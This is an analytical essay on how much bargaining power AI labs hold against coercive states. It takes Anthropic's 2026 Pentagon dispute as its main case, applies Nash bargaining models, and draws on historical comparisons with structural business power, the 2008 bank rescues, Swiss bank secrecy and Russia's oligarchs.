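# How much bargaining power AI labs hold against governments that can coerce them

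## What it means for an AI lab to bargain with a state

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These AI labs sell to governments, businesses and the public, and they set their own rules on how people may use their models and when to release new ones. A government can buy elsewhere, like any customer, but it can also change the law, bar a company from public contracts, or take over its facilities. Whether a lab can keep its rules when a government wants something else depends partly on the law and partly on bargaining power, meaning the ability to get an outcome closer to one's own wishes because the other side would lose more without a deal.

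On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, summoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War). Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department, on terms that ruled out using its model, Claude, to spy on Americans or to build weapons that kill without human oversight. Hegseth wanted both limits removed by Friday, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake*. On Thursday Amodei refused. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the department had threatened to drop Claude from its systems, to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk (which excludes a supplier's products from defence work on security grounds), and to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force Anthropic to remove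 the limits. He also offered to help move the work to another supplier.

Amodei now had to work out how much business Anthropic would lose from a designation and whether a judge would strike it down. Hegseth had to work out who else could do the work on classified networks, where Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to install a model.

### What a safety policy contains

A lab's safety policy usually takes up several documents, and usage restrictions are one part of it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) binds everyone who sends input to the company's products, including customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider. Some prohibitions cover all users, and further requirements apply to high-risk uses and to products such as chatbots for minors. Anthropic monitors use and can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a customer. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) summarises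 the October revision, which added examples based on misuse the company had seen in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations. Some of the offenders were state media outlets and government propaganda offices.

These restrictions are awkward for an army because the supplier can cut it off. A rifle maker cannot disable its rifles after the sale, but a lab that runs its model as a service can shut off access, at least where it controls the servers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats this as a new sort of dependency, in which a supplier's policies can shape what a state can do. The restrictions vary by customer, though. Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security work, has fewer guardrails than the public version.

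Thresholds for training and release make up another part. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic names four levels of capability or use that call for stronger protections:

- models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- models that can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to design new ones;
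- models that companies or governments rely on so heavily that sabotage by the model could lead to catastrophe;
- models that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams, with AI research as the case Anthropic measures for now.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise tracks dangerous capabilities, including biological and chemical ones, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

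The remaining part is testing and review. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a report with its test results, its safeguards and its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a report covers models past the research-automation threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, an external reviewer must read the fuller version and comment on it publicly. A designated officer approves training and release decisions and checks major contracts against the policy, so that officer would review a large defence contract.

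All of this is voluntary, and a lab can rewrite it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, the day of the Pentagon meeting, Anthropic replaced that promise with a conditional one. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong safety case, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it has not matched. Anthropic gave competition as its reason, arguing that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace.

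Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator gains from being visibly unable to concede. A statute can put a company in that position, but a company's own policy does so only weakly, because the other side knows the board could quickly amend it.

### Demands to remove a limit and demands to hold something back

A state can tell a lab to remove a limit, as Hegseth did. It can also tell a lab to delay a model, stop a line of research or keep a result secret. These two kinds of demand put the lab and the state in quite different bargaining positions.

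A state that wants a lab to remove a limit needs the lab to supply a working model without the safeguard and engineers to maintain it. If another lab is willing to supply these, the lab that refuses has less bargaining power. When the state wants something held back, it needs every lab with the same capability to abstain, since a single rival at home or abroad can defeat the purpose. The lab can fairly object that its own restraint would achieve little. But the state needs no engineering help from the lab in this case, and a public release is hard to hide.

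A demand to remove a safeguard almost by definition conflicts with a lab's safety policy, while a demand to hold back may ask for something the lab already favours. Anthropic has stated since April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei's essay on the decision, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps. An order that bound all labs equally would give Anthropic the assurance about competitors that it lacks when it declines to promise a pause on its own.

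A government that orders a lab to refrain from something can still weaken its safety policy if the order requires secrecy. Anthropic allows itself to redact its risk reports to comply with national security restrictions, and it withholds even from its external reviewers what the law forbids it to share. A government that classified a dangerous finding would therefore also remove it from outside review.

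### Outside options and the Nash solution

A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. For a lab that may be other customers; for a state, it may be another lab, an older model or doing without. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash showed that only one rule for dividing the gains from a deal between two parties meets four reasonable conditions. The division must waste nothing, treat identically placed parties alike, not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, and stay the same when options that nobody would have chosen are removed. Under this rule, the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured from its outside option.

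Suppose a deal is worth 100 to the two sides together, the lab's outside option is worth 20 and the state's 60. If the lab gets *x*, it gains *x* − 20 and the state gains (100 − *x*) − 60, or 40 − *x*. The product (*x* − 20)(40 − *x*) is zero at 20 and at 40 and peaks halfway, at 30. So the lab gets 30 and the state 70. Put generally:

lab's payoff = lab's outside option + ½ × (joint value − lab's outside option − state's outside option)

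The expression in brackets is the surplus, here 20, and each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus. If the state loses its substitute supplier and its outside option falls to 20, the surplus rises to 60 and the lab gets 20 + 30 = 50. The lab's payoff rises by 20 only because the state has lost an alternative.

The even split of the surplus is an assumption. In a 1982 model of alternating offers, Ariel Rubinstein showed that the side that loses less from delay gets the larger share. If the state can wait more easily and the lab gets only a quarter of the surplus, the lab ends up with 25 instead of 30.

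On this view, Amodei's offer of a smooth handover weakened his lab's bargaining position, because every point a lab adds to the state's outside option takes half a point off the lab's own payoff. The offer may have had other uses, such as making punishment harder to justify.

The model leaves out the influence a firm gets from the state's dependence on its investment (structural power) and from lobbying and donations (instrumental power). It also assumes that both sides will keep the deal, but a state cannot easily guarantee this because it writes the laws. Two other limits of the model matter more for safety rules.

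### Rules that do not split

Nash assumed that the parties can settle on any point between the extremes, but many safety rules have no middle ground. For example, a weapon either may pick its targets without a human or may not. In a case with the same joint value of 100 and the same outside options of 20 for the lab and 60 for the state, the only possible deals might be one that keeps the limit and one that drops it. If the limit stays, the lab gets 45 and the state 55, so the state refuses because it can get 60 elsewhere. If the limit goes, the lab gets 15 and the state 85, so the lab refuses because it can get 20 elsewhere. They reach no deal, although either deal would be worth 20 more than their outside options combined.

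The state could close the gap by paying the lab 10 to drop the limit, which would leave both better off than parting. But Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, which implies that no payment would have been enough. The two sides would then have to bargain over something else that can be divided, such as the limit's scope, its duration or the degree of human control. Amodei reported that the company had offered joint research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

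Under an all-or-nothing rule, a small change in either side's outside option often has no effect, while a slightly larger one decides whether the limit stays. The state accepts the limit if the value of its alternative falls from 60 to 54, and the lab gives the limit up if the value of its own alternative falls from 20 to 14.

### Threats and when to give in to them

A coercive state, meaning one that is able and willing to impose serious costs on a firm, can lower the lab's outside option. Suppose the state threatens a penalty that would cost the lab 40 if the talks failed. The lab's outside option drops from 20 to −20, and under the Nash rule its payoff falls from 30 to 10, even if the state never imposes the penalty. Punishing the lab would usually hurt the state too, through lost services or lawsuits, which lowers the state's own outside option.

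| Case | Lab's outside option | State's outside option | Lab gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| State loses its substitute supplier | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| State can impose a penalty of 40 | −20 | 60 | 10 | 90 |
| Same penalty, which costs the state 10 | −20 | 50 | 15 | 85 |

A threat improves the state's terms if the lab believes it and if carrying it out would hurt the lab more than the state. Amodei called the threats of designation and of using the Defense Production Act contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The two descriptions of Claude do conflict, but the threats are compatible as bargaining moves because both make refusal worse for the lab.

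Under a simple rule, a lab should comply when it would lose less by complying than it would expect to lose by refusing, which is the penalty times the chance that the state imposes it and it survives in court. Suppose the lab would lose 25 by dropping a limit, counting lost staff, lost trust and whatever weight it gives to the harm. The penalty is 100, and the lab sees an 80% chance that the state imposes it. If the penalty has a 50% chance of surviving in court, the expected loss from refusing is 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40, so the lab should comply. If that chance is only 20%, the expected loss is 16, so the lab should refuse.

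Courts are slow, however, and customers may leave before a judge rules, so a state with a weak legal case can still win if the penalty takes effect early. If the lab loses 20 of the 100 before any ruling and never recovers it, the expected loss in the weak legal case becomes 0.8 × (20 + 0.2 × 80) = 28.8, and complying is again the better choice for the lab.

Anthropic received its designation on 4 March. Amodei called it legally unsound in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), announced a court challenge and told customers that it plainly covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. If he was right, the penalty was small and unlikely to survive, so refusing was sensible under the rule. But he had a reason to describe the damage as narrow, because customers' worry was part of the damage. He had also refused a week earlier, before he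 knew how far the designation would reach, which suggests that he thought complying would be very harmful. That harm can include the next demand, because a lab that gives way once teaches the government that threats work.

### Exit and the obsolescing bargain

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes between leaving an organisation or state one is unhappy with (exit) and complaining to try to change it (voice). Voice has more influence when exit is a believable alternative. For a firm facing a government, exit means moving capital, staff or operations out of that government's reach, or threatening to. Giving up a defence contract is a much smaller step because the firm stays under the same laws, and its open letters and lawsuits in that country are voice.

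AI labs are hard to relocate. A trained model is a set of files, but the chips, data centres and power supply are much harder to move, staff have homes and visas, and a government can restrict exports of the technology itself. Anthropic has also made it hard for itself to threaten to leave the United States by presenting itself as a defender of American power. Amodei wrote that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it supports strong export controls on chips.

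*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the economist Raymond Vernon, describes what happens to firms that cannot leave a country, using companies that extracted raw materials abroad as examples. Before a company digs a mine, the host government needs its money and skill and offers generous terms. Once the mine is working, the company cannot take it away, the risk that justified those terms has passed, and local officials have learned the business. The government then raises taxes, rewrites the contract or takes over the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Stephen Kobrin tested the idea on manufacturing in developing countries in 1987 and did not find the same built-in decline in firms' bargaining power, because the host still needs the firm where technology keeps changing.

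An AI lab resembles both. Its data centres are as fixed as a mine, but a model becomes outdated within months and the state will want the next one. The state also becomes harder to separate from the lab as it uses the lab's models. By February 2026 the Pentagon and other agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and the more deeply staff build a model into such work, the harder it is to switch. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes that the state buy models in a way that lets it replace any one of them, which would keep its outside option from shrinking as it comes to rely on the technology.

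## The structural power of capital and the bank rescues of 2008

In a market economy, private owners decide how much to invest, where to build and whom to hire, while politicians answer to voters for the results. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much influence this gives business over government. This influence is called structural power, and unlike instrumental power, it does not require a firm to do anything. A finance minister who expects companies to cut investment may drop a tax before any executive complains. An AI lab that expects a government to respect its usage restrictions because the economy depends on its models is relying on structural power.

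### Lindblom and Block

Charles Lindblom set out the best-known version of the argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that executives make decisions about jobs, prices and growth that matter as much to the public as most government decisions. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it cannot order the company to invest and to do it well, so it has to offer inducements such as tax breaks, subsidies or lighter rules. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business, since no other interest group controls something politicians need so constantly. Good Authority, a political science website, gives the example of the Swedish industrialist Jacob Wallenberg, who warned before an election that entrepreneurs might leave the country or turn to other things. Limits on political donations would not affect this sort of influence, because it comes from the freedom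 to choose where to invest.

In a later article, *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom stressed that the punishment is automatic. Investors don't have to organise a strike, because each company that expects lower profits trims its own plans, and unemployment rises.

Marxists had long claimed that the state serves the owners of capital, but officials are mostly not owners and often dislike what owners want. The sociologist Fred Block addressed this puzzle in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977), an essay later included in his *Revising state theory* (1987). He argued that officials need economic activity to keep their jobs, because it brings in taxes, keeps lenders willing to lend and keeps voters content. That activity depends on business confidence, meaning executives' judgement of whether the economic and political climate suits investment. When a reform damages confidence, investment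 drops and officials retreat.

Block thought this veto weakens in wars and deep depressions. In a war, state orders keep factories busy, and governments control prices and the movement of money. In a depression, investment is already so low that officials have less reason to fear a further fall. In both cases, they can extend the state's powers over the objections of business. This exception matters for AI labs because security agencies usually justify their demands by citing an emergency.

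### How often business loses

David Vogel objected that a permanent privileged position could not explain why the political power of business rose and fell. He made the case in *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987) and at greater length in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989). Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, Congress passed major laws on car safety, air pollution, workplace safety and consumer products, often against the wishes of the industries concerned. Business regained ground from the late 1970s. Vogel linked these swings to the economy, arguing that voters were more willing to impose costs on companies while they took prosperity for granted and grew cautious once they doubted it.

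A defender of Lindblom could reply that these were tolerable losses. Car makers passed on the cost of seat belts and went on building cars, so the laws never threatened investment, and proposals that would have done so may never have reached a vote. The reply has some force, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any business defeat can be dismissed as unimportant. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, proposes treating structural power as a set of mutual dependencies between business and the state. On this view, some firms have structural power and others do not, and some states can play companies off against each other.

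### Przeworski and Wallerstein's model

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein attacked the theory's logic, though their earlier work had seemed to support it. In their *General Introduction* to Wallerstein's selected works, Frieden and Przeworski recall that Przeworski and Wallerstein had shown why workers might rationally leave capital in private hands. If workers take a larger share of income now, owners invest less and there is less to share later, so patient workers hold back. In that model the wage both divides income and sets the reward for investing.

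In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined what happens when a government can also use taxes and transfers. The outcome depends on which tax it chooses.

Suppose an owner can either spend 100 in profit now or invest it for a year at a return of 10%. Without taxes, the choice is between 100 now and 110 next year. If the government takes half of all profits as they arise, the owner can spend 50 now, or invest it, earn 5, pay 2.50 in tax and end up with 52.50. The return has fallen from 10% to 5%, so owners will invest less. This is the case that Lindblom's argument fits.

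Suppose the government taxes only the profits that owners take out of the business and leaves reinvested profits alone. At the same 50% rate, the owner can still spend 50 today. But the owner can also invest the whole 100, have 110 next year, take it out and keep 55. Since 55 is 10% more than 50, the reward for waiting is what it was without the tax. With a tax rate *t* and a return *r*, the comparison is

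(1 − *t*)(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *t*) = 1 + *r*

and the tax cancels out, provided that it stays the same in both years. Owners are poorer, of course, so the result also requires that poorer owners split their money between present and future in the same proportions as before.

A government can therefore redistribute a great deal. Imagine an economy that produces 100. Workers earn and spend 60, and owners receive 40, of which they invest 15 and spend 25. An 80% tax on what owners spend raises 20. If the government gives that 20 to workers, workers consume 80 and owners consume 5, while investment stays at 15. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment, once the right taxes are in place.

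A higher tax on withdrawn profits discourages investment when owners expect it but it has not yet taken effect. Suppose the tax is 20% today, the owner expects it to be 40% next year, and investment returns 10% a year. Withdrawing 100 of profit now leaves 80 after tax. Investing it for a year and then withdrawing the 110 leaves 66. The owner would lose 17.5% by waiting, so the owner takes the money out of the business. Once the 40% rate is in place and everyone expects it to last, the owner can have 60 now or 66 next year, so investing again pays 10%.

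| Tax on the owner's 100 | Kept if spent now | Kept if invested for a year | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| 50% on all profits | 50 | 52.50 | 5% |
| 50% on withdrawn profits, in both years | 50 | 55 | 10% |
| 20% on withdrawn profits, rising to 40% next year | 80 | 66 | −17.5% |
| 40% on withdrawn profits, after the rise | 60 | 66 | 10% |

The increase can do damage even when it is uncertain. If the owner sees a one-in-four chance of it, the expected reward for waiting falls from 10% to about 3%, and the reward disappears when the chance is a little over one in three. A party that promises heavy redistribution can therefore frighten investors as it rises in the polls, even if its policy would do no harm once in force. Governments could try to avoid this by acting without warning, but investors who have been surprised once will watch for another surprise.

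Phasing in a tax gradually makes the waiting period longer. Howitt and Sinn found in *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation* (1989) that when investors foresee changes in tax rates, a consumption-type tax like the one in the example can distort investment more than an ordinary income tax.

Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, found that open borders do not restore the older theory. Owners' ability to move their money abroad constrains a government only while they expect taxes to rise. If the tax on uninvested profits is stable, the government in effect bears part of the cost of each investment, through the tax it forgoes, and takes the same share of the proceeds. The owner's percentage return is the same as without the tax, so the tax gives the owner no reason to move. If investors expect the rate to rise, they expect the government to take a larger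 share of the proceeds than it bore of the cost, which makes a factory abroad more attractive.

Governments rarely use such a tax. It requires officials to tell investment from consumption, and owners have reason to disguise one as the other. Evidence also suggests that weak investment affects policy. Swank's *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (1992) covers 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and finds that low business investment was associated with corporate tax cuts, more strongly during economic crises. That pattern fits structural dependence, but it would also appear if governments simply believed that tax cuts help in a slump.

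The point about expectations applies to coercion as well as taxes. A settled rule that a lab must supply the armed forces on certain terms may cost it money, but investors can work out how much. When the government threatens to use emergency powers, as the Pentagon did against Anthropic in February 2026, investors can't predict what it will demand of the next model. That uncertainty would worry investors in every lab, including labs that had agreed to everything the government asked.

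### Deliberate threats and officials' beliefs

Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that the fear of disinvestment signals trouble to officials but does not indicate which policy to adopt, and that lobbying supplies the specifics. They also showed that the strength of the signal depends on which level of government makes the decisions. Before the 1930s, the individual states made most American social policy, and a company could move from one state to another. The Depression shifted the decisions to Washington, so companies could no longer escape them by changing states, and Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935.

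Lindblom and Block described structural power as working without anyone intending it. Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural power and bank bailouts*, added that firms can also use their structural position on purpose. Instrumental power, too, can work without intent or be used deliberately.

| | Works without a deliberate act | The firm uses it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | A minister drops a tax for fear of job losses | A bank tells ministers that it can live without their market |
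| Instrumental | A regulator who came from banking shares the bankers' outlook | Lobbying, donations, publicity campaigns |

Tasha Fairfield's *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* (2015), a study of tax politics, treats structural power as depending on whether policymakers expect a measure to drive investment away, whatever would actually happen. A firm can therefore have structural power because policymakers believe its bluff, or lack it because they wrongly doubt that it would leave.

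The Dutch government once spent a year defending a tax cut on the basis of such a belief. In October 2017, Mark Rutte's coalition announced that it would abolish the tax on dividends, which none of its parties had proposed in the election. Officials first put the cost at €1.4 billion a year and later at €1.9 billion. Shell, Unilever and other multinationals had lobbied for the change for about a decade without success. This time, no left-wing party sat in the coalition, and Unilever, which had just fought off a takeover, was deciding whether to put its single headquarters in Britain or the Netherlands.

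The Central Planning Bureau, the government's own economic forecaster, expected the plan to bring no gain in jobs. Voter support for it fell from 25% in November 2017 to 13% the following September. Rutte kept the plan, arguing that big companies would leave without it. Then, on 5 October 2018, Unilever gave up its move to Rotterdam because British shareholders objected. Within hours the government said it would reconsider, and a few days later it dropped the plan.

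The case lets researchers separate structural power into links between pairs of actors and trace each one. A firm can lobby ministers directly, dismiss workers, who can vote the ministers out, move abroad, or pay for reports and campaigns that reach voters through the press. The lobbying continued throughout, and the press had turned against the companies months before the end, but the government dropped the policy only when Unilever's choice of headquarters was no longer at stake. This is only one case, and Unilever's decision may also have given Rutte a convenient excuse to drop a policy that was hurting him.

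Unilever unified under its British parent company in 2020, and Shell moved its headquarters to London in 2022. Rutte had been right that the companies might leave, but few jobs went with them, as the forecasters would have predicted.

### Why HSBC could refuse and Wells Fargo could not

The bank rescues of October 2008 look at first like a pure case of business power, since governments spent enormous sums to save the companies that had caused the crisis. The evidence supports that view for the industry as a whole. According to Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, countries with bigger financial sectors spent a larger share of national income on rescues. No government could let its payments system stop, and bankers did not need to point this out.

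The US and British governments both offered their banks emergency loans, guarantees and new capital, and wanted healthy banks to take state capital alongside weak ones. If only weak banks took it, lenders would know which banks to pull their money from. If healthy banks also took it, the state would own a share of banks that were likely to recover.

On 13 October Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them that the government would buy $125 billion of their shares. Wells Fargo was in better shape than most, and its chairman, Richard Kovacevich, wanted to know why he was there. Paulson pointed to the bank regulators in the room and said Kovacevich would get a call the next day telling him that Wells Fargo was short of capital and could not raise money privately. All nine banks accepted that day.

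The British government also wanted HSBC in its rescue scheme, but HSBC refused and threatened to go to court. Royal Bank of Scotland, Lloyds and HBOS, all in trouble, took £37 billion between them, and the state ended up owning the weakest part of the industry.

Culpepper and Reinke explain the difference by where the banks earned their money. Large American banks could not defy their regulators because their future income depended on the American market. HSBC had deposits and customers across Asia and elsewhere, and Britain was a fairly small part of its business. The British regulator could have made the same demand as Paulson, but HSBC had much less to lose by refusing.

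Under the bargaining model, a firm should refuse when compliance costs more than the expected penalty. Suppose two banks are each worth 100, and a hostile regulator could destroy a quarter of whatever business lies within its reach. One bank has 80% of its business elsewhere, so it risks losing a quarter of 20, or 5. The other has 10% elsewhere and risks losing 22.5. If accepting the government's capital on the government's terms costs either of them 10, the first refuses and the second accepts. The two banks may be equally large and equally important to the economy, but they choose differently because the first has a larger share of its business outside the state's reach.

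Speed also mattered, because lenders would have reacted to Paulson's phone call within hours, long before a judge could consider whether the regulators had acted lawfully. A bank with plenty of business abroad could withstand the wait for a court ruling.

Several facts complicate this account. Barclays, another British bank, also avoided state capital, by raising about £7 billion from mostly Gulf investors. Its outside option was another rich source of capital, whereas HSBC's was its business abroad. The British terms were harsher than the American ones in one respect, since participating banks paid 12% a year on their preference shares, compared with 5% in America. And in February 2009 a panel appointed by Congress estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for bank securities worth about $176 billion, which does not suggest that Washington could dictate terms to its banks.

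Even so, the healthy American banks took government capital they had wanted to refuse. The US Treasury eventually got back more than it had put into banks, while Britain sold its last shares in the former Royal Bank of Scotland in 2025, having lost roughly £10 billion on the rescue. Instrumental power would suggest that American banks were better placed to refuse, since Paulson had run Goldman Sachs and they were famous for their access to the Treasury, yet they were the ones who had to accept the money.

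Woll (2016) agrees that lobbying cannot explain why the rescues varied, but finds that the financial industry did best where it was disorganised and did not act together, because the government then had to carry the burden alone. Danish banks, for example, acted through their association and agreed to cover part of the losses, while the Irish government guaranteed around €440 billion of bank liabilities by itself.

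Woll examines how an industry pushes costs onto the state, while Culpepper and Reinke ask whether one firm can refuse the state. AI labs face the second question when a defence ministry makes demands on them one at a time. The economy may depend heavily on AI while each lab depends more on the government than the government does on it.

### How American prosecutors broke Swiss bank secrecy

HSBC's foreign income protected it from the British government, but such income gives a firm little protection if another state controls something it needs everywhere. A Swiss law of 1934 made it a crime for bankers to disclose clients' accounts, and for decades Swiss governments resisted American requests for the names of tax evaders. Patrick Emmenegger's *The Long Arm of Justice* (2015) shows how the United States overcame this resistance after 2008 by threatening Swiss banks' access to its financial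 market.

UBS, the largest Swiss bank, had a big American business and many American clients with undeclared accounts. In February 2009 it paid $780 million to avoid prosecution and, with the Swiss regulator's approval, handed over about 250 clients' names. In August the Swiss government agreed to pass on details of about 4,450 accounts. UBS might have lost its American licences if it had been convicted, and Switzerland could not risk losing the bank. By threatening UBS, the United States obtained client details that it had not obtained by pressing the Swiss government.

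Wegelin, a private bank founded in 1741, had no branch outside Switzerland and took on clients who were leaving UBS. It was still exposed to US prosecutors because, like almost every bank, it needed to move dollars, and it did so through an account with UBS in Connecticut. Prosecutors indicted it in 2012 and seized more than $16 million from that account. The following January Wegelin pleaded guilty and said it would close.

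In 2010 Congress extended the threat to foreign banks generally, with a law that puts a 30% tax on many payments from American sources to any foreign bank that does not report its American clients. The United States had help from the G20 countries, which threatened to blacklist tax havens in the spring of 2009, and from whistleblowers, who supplied much of the evidence. But UBS had handed over client names before the G20 met. By 2018 Switzerland was automatically sending account data to dozens of foreign tax authorities.

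HSBC faced the same power. In 2012, four years after it turned down the British government, it paid American authorities $1.9 billion over money laundering and breaches of sanctions. It still had some leverage. British officials warned Washington that prosecuting the bank could destabilize the financial system, and it avoided a conviction.

A government's reach over an AI lab therefore depends on the lab's suppliers and business partners as well as its sales. An American lab with most of its customers abroad would still run its models on chips and in data centres subject to American law. A supply chain risk designation, like the indictment of Wegelin, hurts its target mainly through what other companies must then do.

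### When a firm has structural power

The studies support a conditional claim. A firm can expect a government to give way, without lobbying, to the extent that:

- the state would lose something it cannot soon replace from another firm, so that the firm's own refusal matters and not just the industry's importance;
- most of the firm's business, including its suppliers, financing and means of payment, lies beyond that state's reach;
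- officials believe that the firm would really withdraw, whether or not it would;
- the policy is still a prospect that investors fear, since a settled burden deters them much less;
- no war or slump has made officials willing to accept the loss of investment.

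## How the Kremlin subordinated Russia's oligarchs

A firm's power to withhold investment matters less when the state can seize its assets and have someone else run them. An oil field produces about as much oil under a new owner. Between 2000 and 2004, Vladimir Putin's government used prosecutors, tax inspectors and state companies to take the main businesses of three of Russia's most prominent tycoons, and the others stopped opposing it in public. A few years earlier, many observers had believed that the tycoons controlled the state.

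### Who the oligarchs were

Russians use the word "oligarch" for a few men who became very rich after the Soviet Union collapsed and spent part of the money on political influence. Several began with banks that held government accounts. Their biggest gains came from the loans-for-shares auctions of 1995–97. The government was short of cash, so it borrowed from the banks and pledged shares in state companies as security. It never repaid the loans, and the banks auctioned the shares themselves, usually to their own affiliates. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, got 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million. By mid-2003, Yukos's market value was more than $30 billion.

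Vladimir Potanin acquired the metals company Norilsk Nickel in the same way. Boris Berezovsky had interests in the oil company Sibneft and influence over ORT, the most-watched television channel. Vladimir Gusinsky, who had started in banking, owned NTV, the leading private channel. These men helped fund Boris Yeltsin's 1996 re-election campaign and gave him favourable coverage. Afterwards Potanin became a deputy prime minister and Berezovsky got a post on the Security Council.

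Economists at the World Bank called this kind of influence, in which firms pay officials to write rules in their favour, "state capture". *Evolution of Business-State Interaction in Russia* (Yakovlev, 2005) explains why it flourished in Moscow. A few federal agencies handed out export quotas, cheap central bank loans, customs privileges and state property, and one decision could earn a company tens of millions of dollars. But officials could not guarantee their decisions, because a rival might pay for a different one the next day. The fight over public money helped drive the state into default in August 1998, and many businessmen then wanted a stronger government themselves.

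Tompson (2005), in *Putin and the 'Oligarchs'*, thinks the word "oligarch" exaggerates the independence of Russia's leading businessmen. They owed their fortunes to officials' patronage and needed that patronage to continue, they rarely cooperated, and the state money diverted to Yeltsin's campaign far exceeded their own contributions. Still, they owned a great deal. By the end of 2001, eight groups of shareholders controlled 85% of the value of Russia's 64 largest private companies.

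### Gusinsky's arrest and the July meeting

Putin, who became president in May 2000, had promised before the election that the oligarchs would cease to exist as a class. Gusinsky was the first target. He had backed Putin's opponents, and NTV had reported critically on the war in Chechnya. Police arrested him on 13 June over an alleged privatisation fraud and held him for three days in a Moscow prison.

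On 20 July Gusinsky signed an agreement to sell his group, Media-Most, to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom for $300 million and the cancellation of $473 million in debts. An annex, which the press minister also signed, included a promise to end the criminal case. Prosecutors dropped it within a week, and Gusinsky left for Spain, where he disowned the deal, saying he had been coerced. Gazprom, a major creditor, went to court over the debts instead and took control of NTV in April 2001. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Russia had used Gusinsky's detention as part of "commercial bargaining strategies".

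Other owners came under pressure that summer. Prosecutors tried to reopen the sale of Norilsk Nickel, investigators raided four subsidiaries of the oil company TNK, and rumours spread that the head of the oil company Lukoil would soon be jailed. Putin then repeatedly stepped in as the owner's protector, and the pressure eased. Tompson calls this a "catch-and-release" campaign. It taught the owners that they were vulnerable and that Putin could withdraw his protection.

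On 28 July Putin met 21 leading businessmen. Participants said he promised not to redistribute property or overturn the privatisations of the 1990s, and expected them to stay out of politics in return. Nobody wrote this down, though investors and journalists soon treated it as a settled contract. The Kremlin published only Putin's bland opening remarks, in which he told the guests that they had largely formed the state themselves and should not "blame the mirror". An official later told Tompson that the real understandings came from private meetings with individual businessmen that summer. Weeks before the July meeting, the prime minister, Mikhail Kasyanov, had also ruled out a campaign against past privatisations, except for sales that broke the law.

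Although Berezovsky had helped Putin to power, he went into exile in autumn 2000 and gave up his 49% stake in the television channel ORT, which left the government in full control of it. Most Russians then got their news from television, so by the spring of 2001 no owner could count on reaching a national audience with a complaint against the Kremlin.

### The destruction of Yukos

Khodorkovsky was richer than Gusinsky, and by 2003 investors considered Yukos one of the best-run companies in Russia. He broke the supposed contract more openly than anyone else. He funded opposition parties, hinted at a political career, and lobbied parliament against higher oil taxes. Yukos negotiated with China over a pipeline and with American oil companies over the sale of a large stake. At a televised meeting in February 2003, he told Putin that the state oil company Rosneft's recent purchase of a smaller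 firm looked corrupt.

The police arrested Khodorkovsky's business partner Platon Lebedev in July. On 25 October they arrested Khodorkovsky when his plane landed in Novosibirsk. The Moscow stock market fell by about a tenth on the next trading day. Putin's chief of staff, who reportedly opposed the arrest, resigned within a week.

After the criminal case removed Yukos's owner, the tax authorities took the company. Like other Russian oil firms, Yukos had cut its taxes by selling oil cheaply to its own trading companies in low-tax regions. The tax ministry disallowed the arrangement, demanded $3.4 billion for the year 2000, and then reassessed later years with doubled penalties. By December 2004 the total had passed $25 billion. According to Yukos, the bills for 2001 and 2002 each exceeded its revenue for that year. Courts froze its assets, so it could not sell them to pay.

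On 19 December the government auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, the unit that produced about 60% of Yukos's oil. An investment bank hired by the government had valued it at roughly $15–17 billion after tax debts. Baikalfinansgrup, a shell company formed less than two weeks earlier, bought it for $9.35 billion, and three days later Rosneft bought the shell company.

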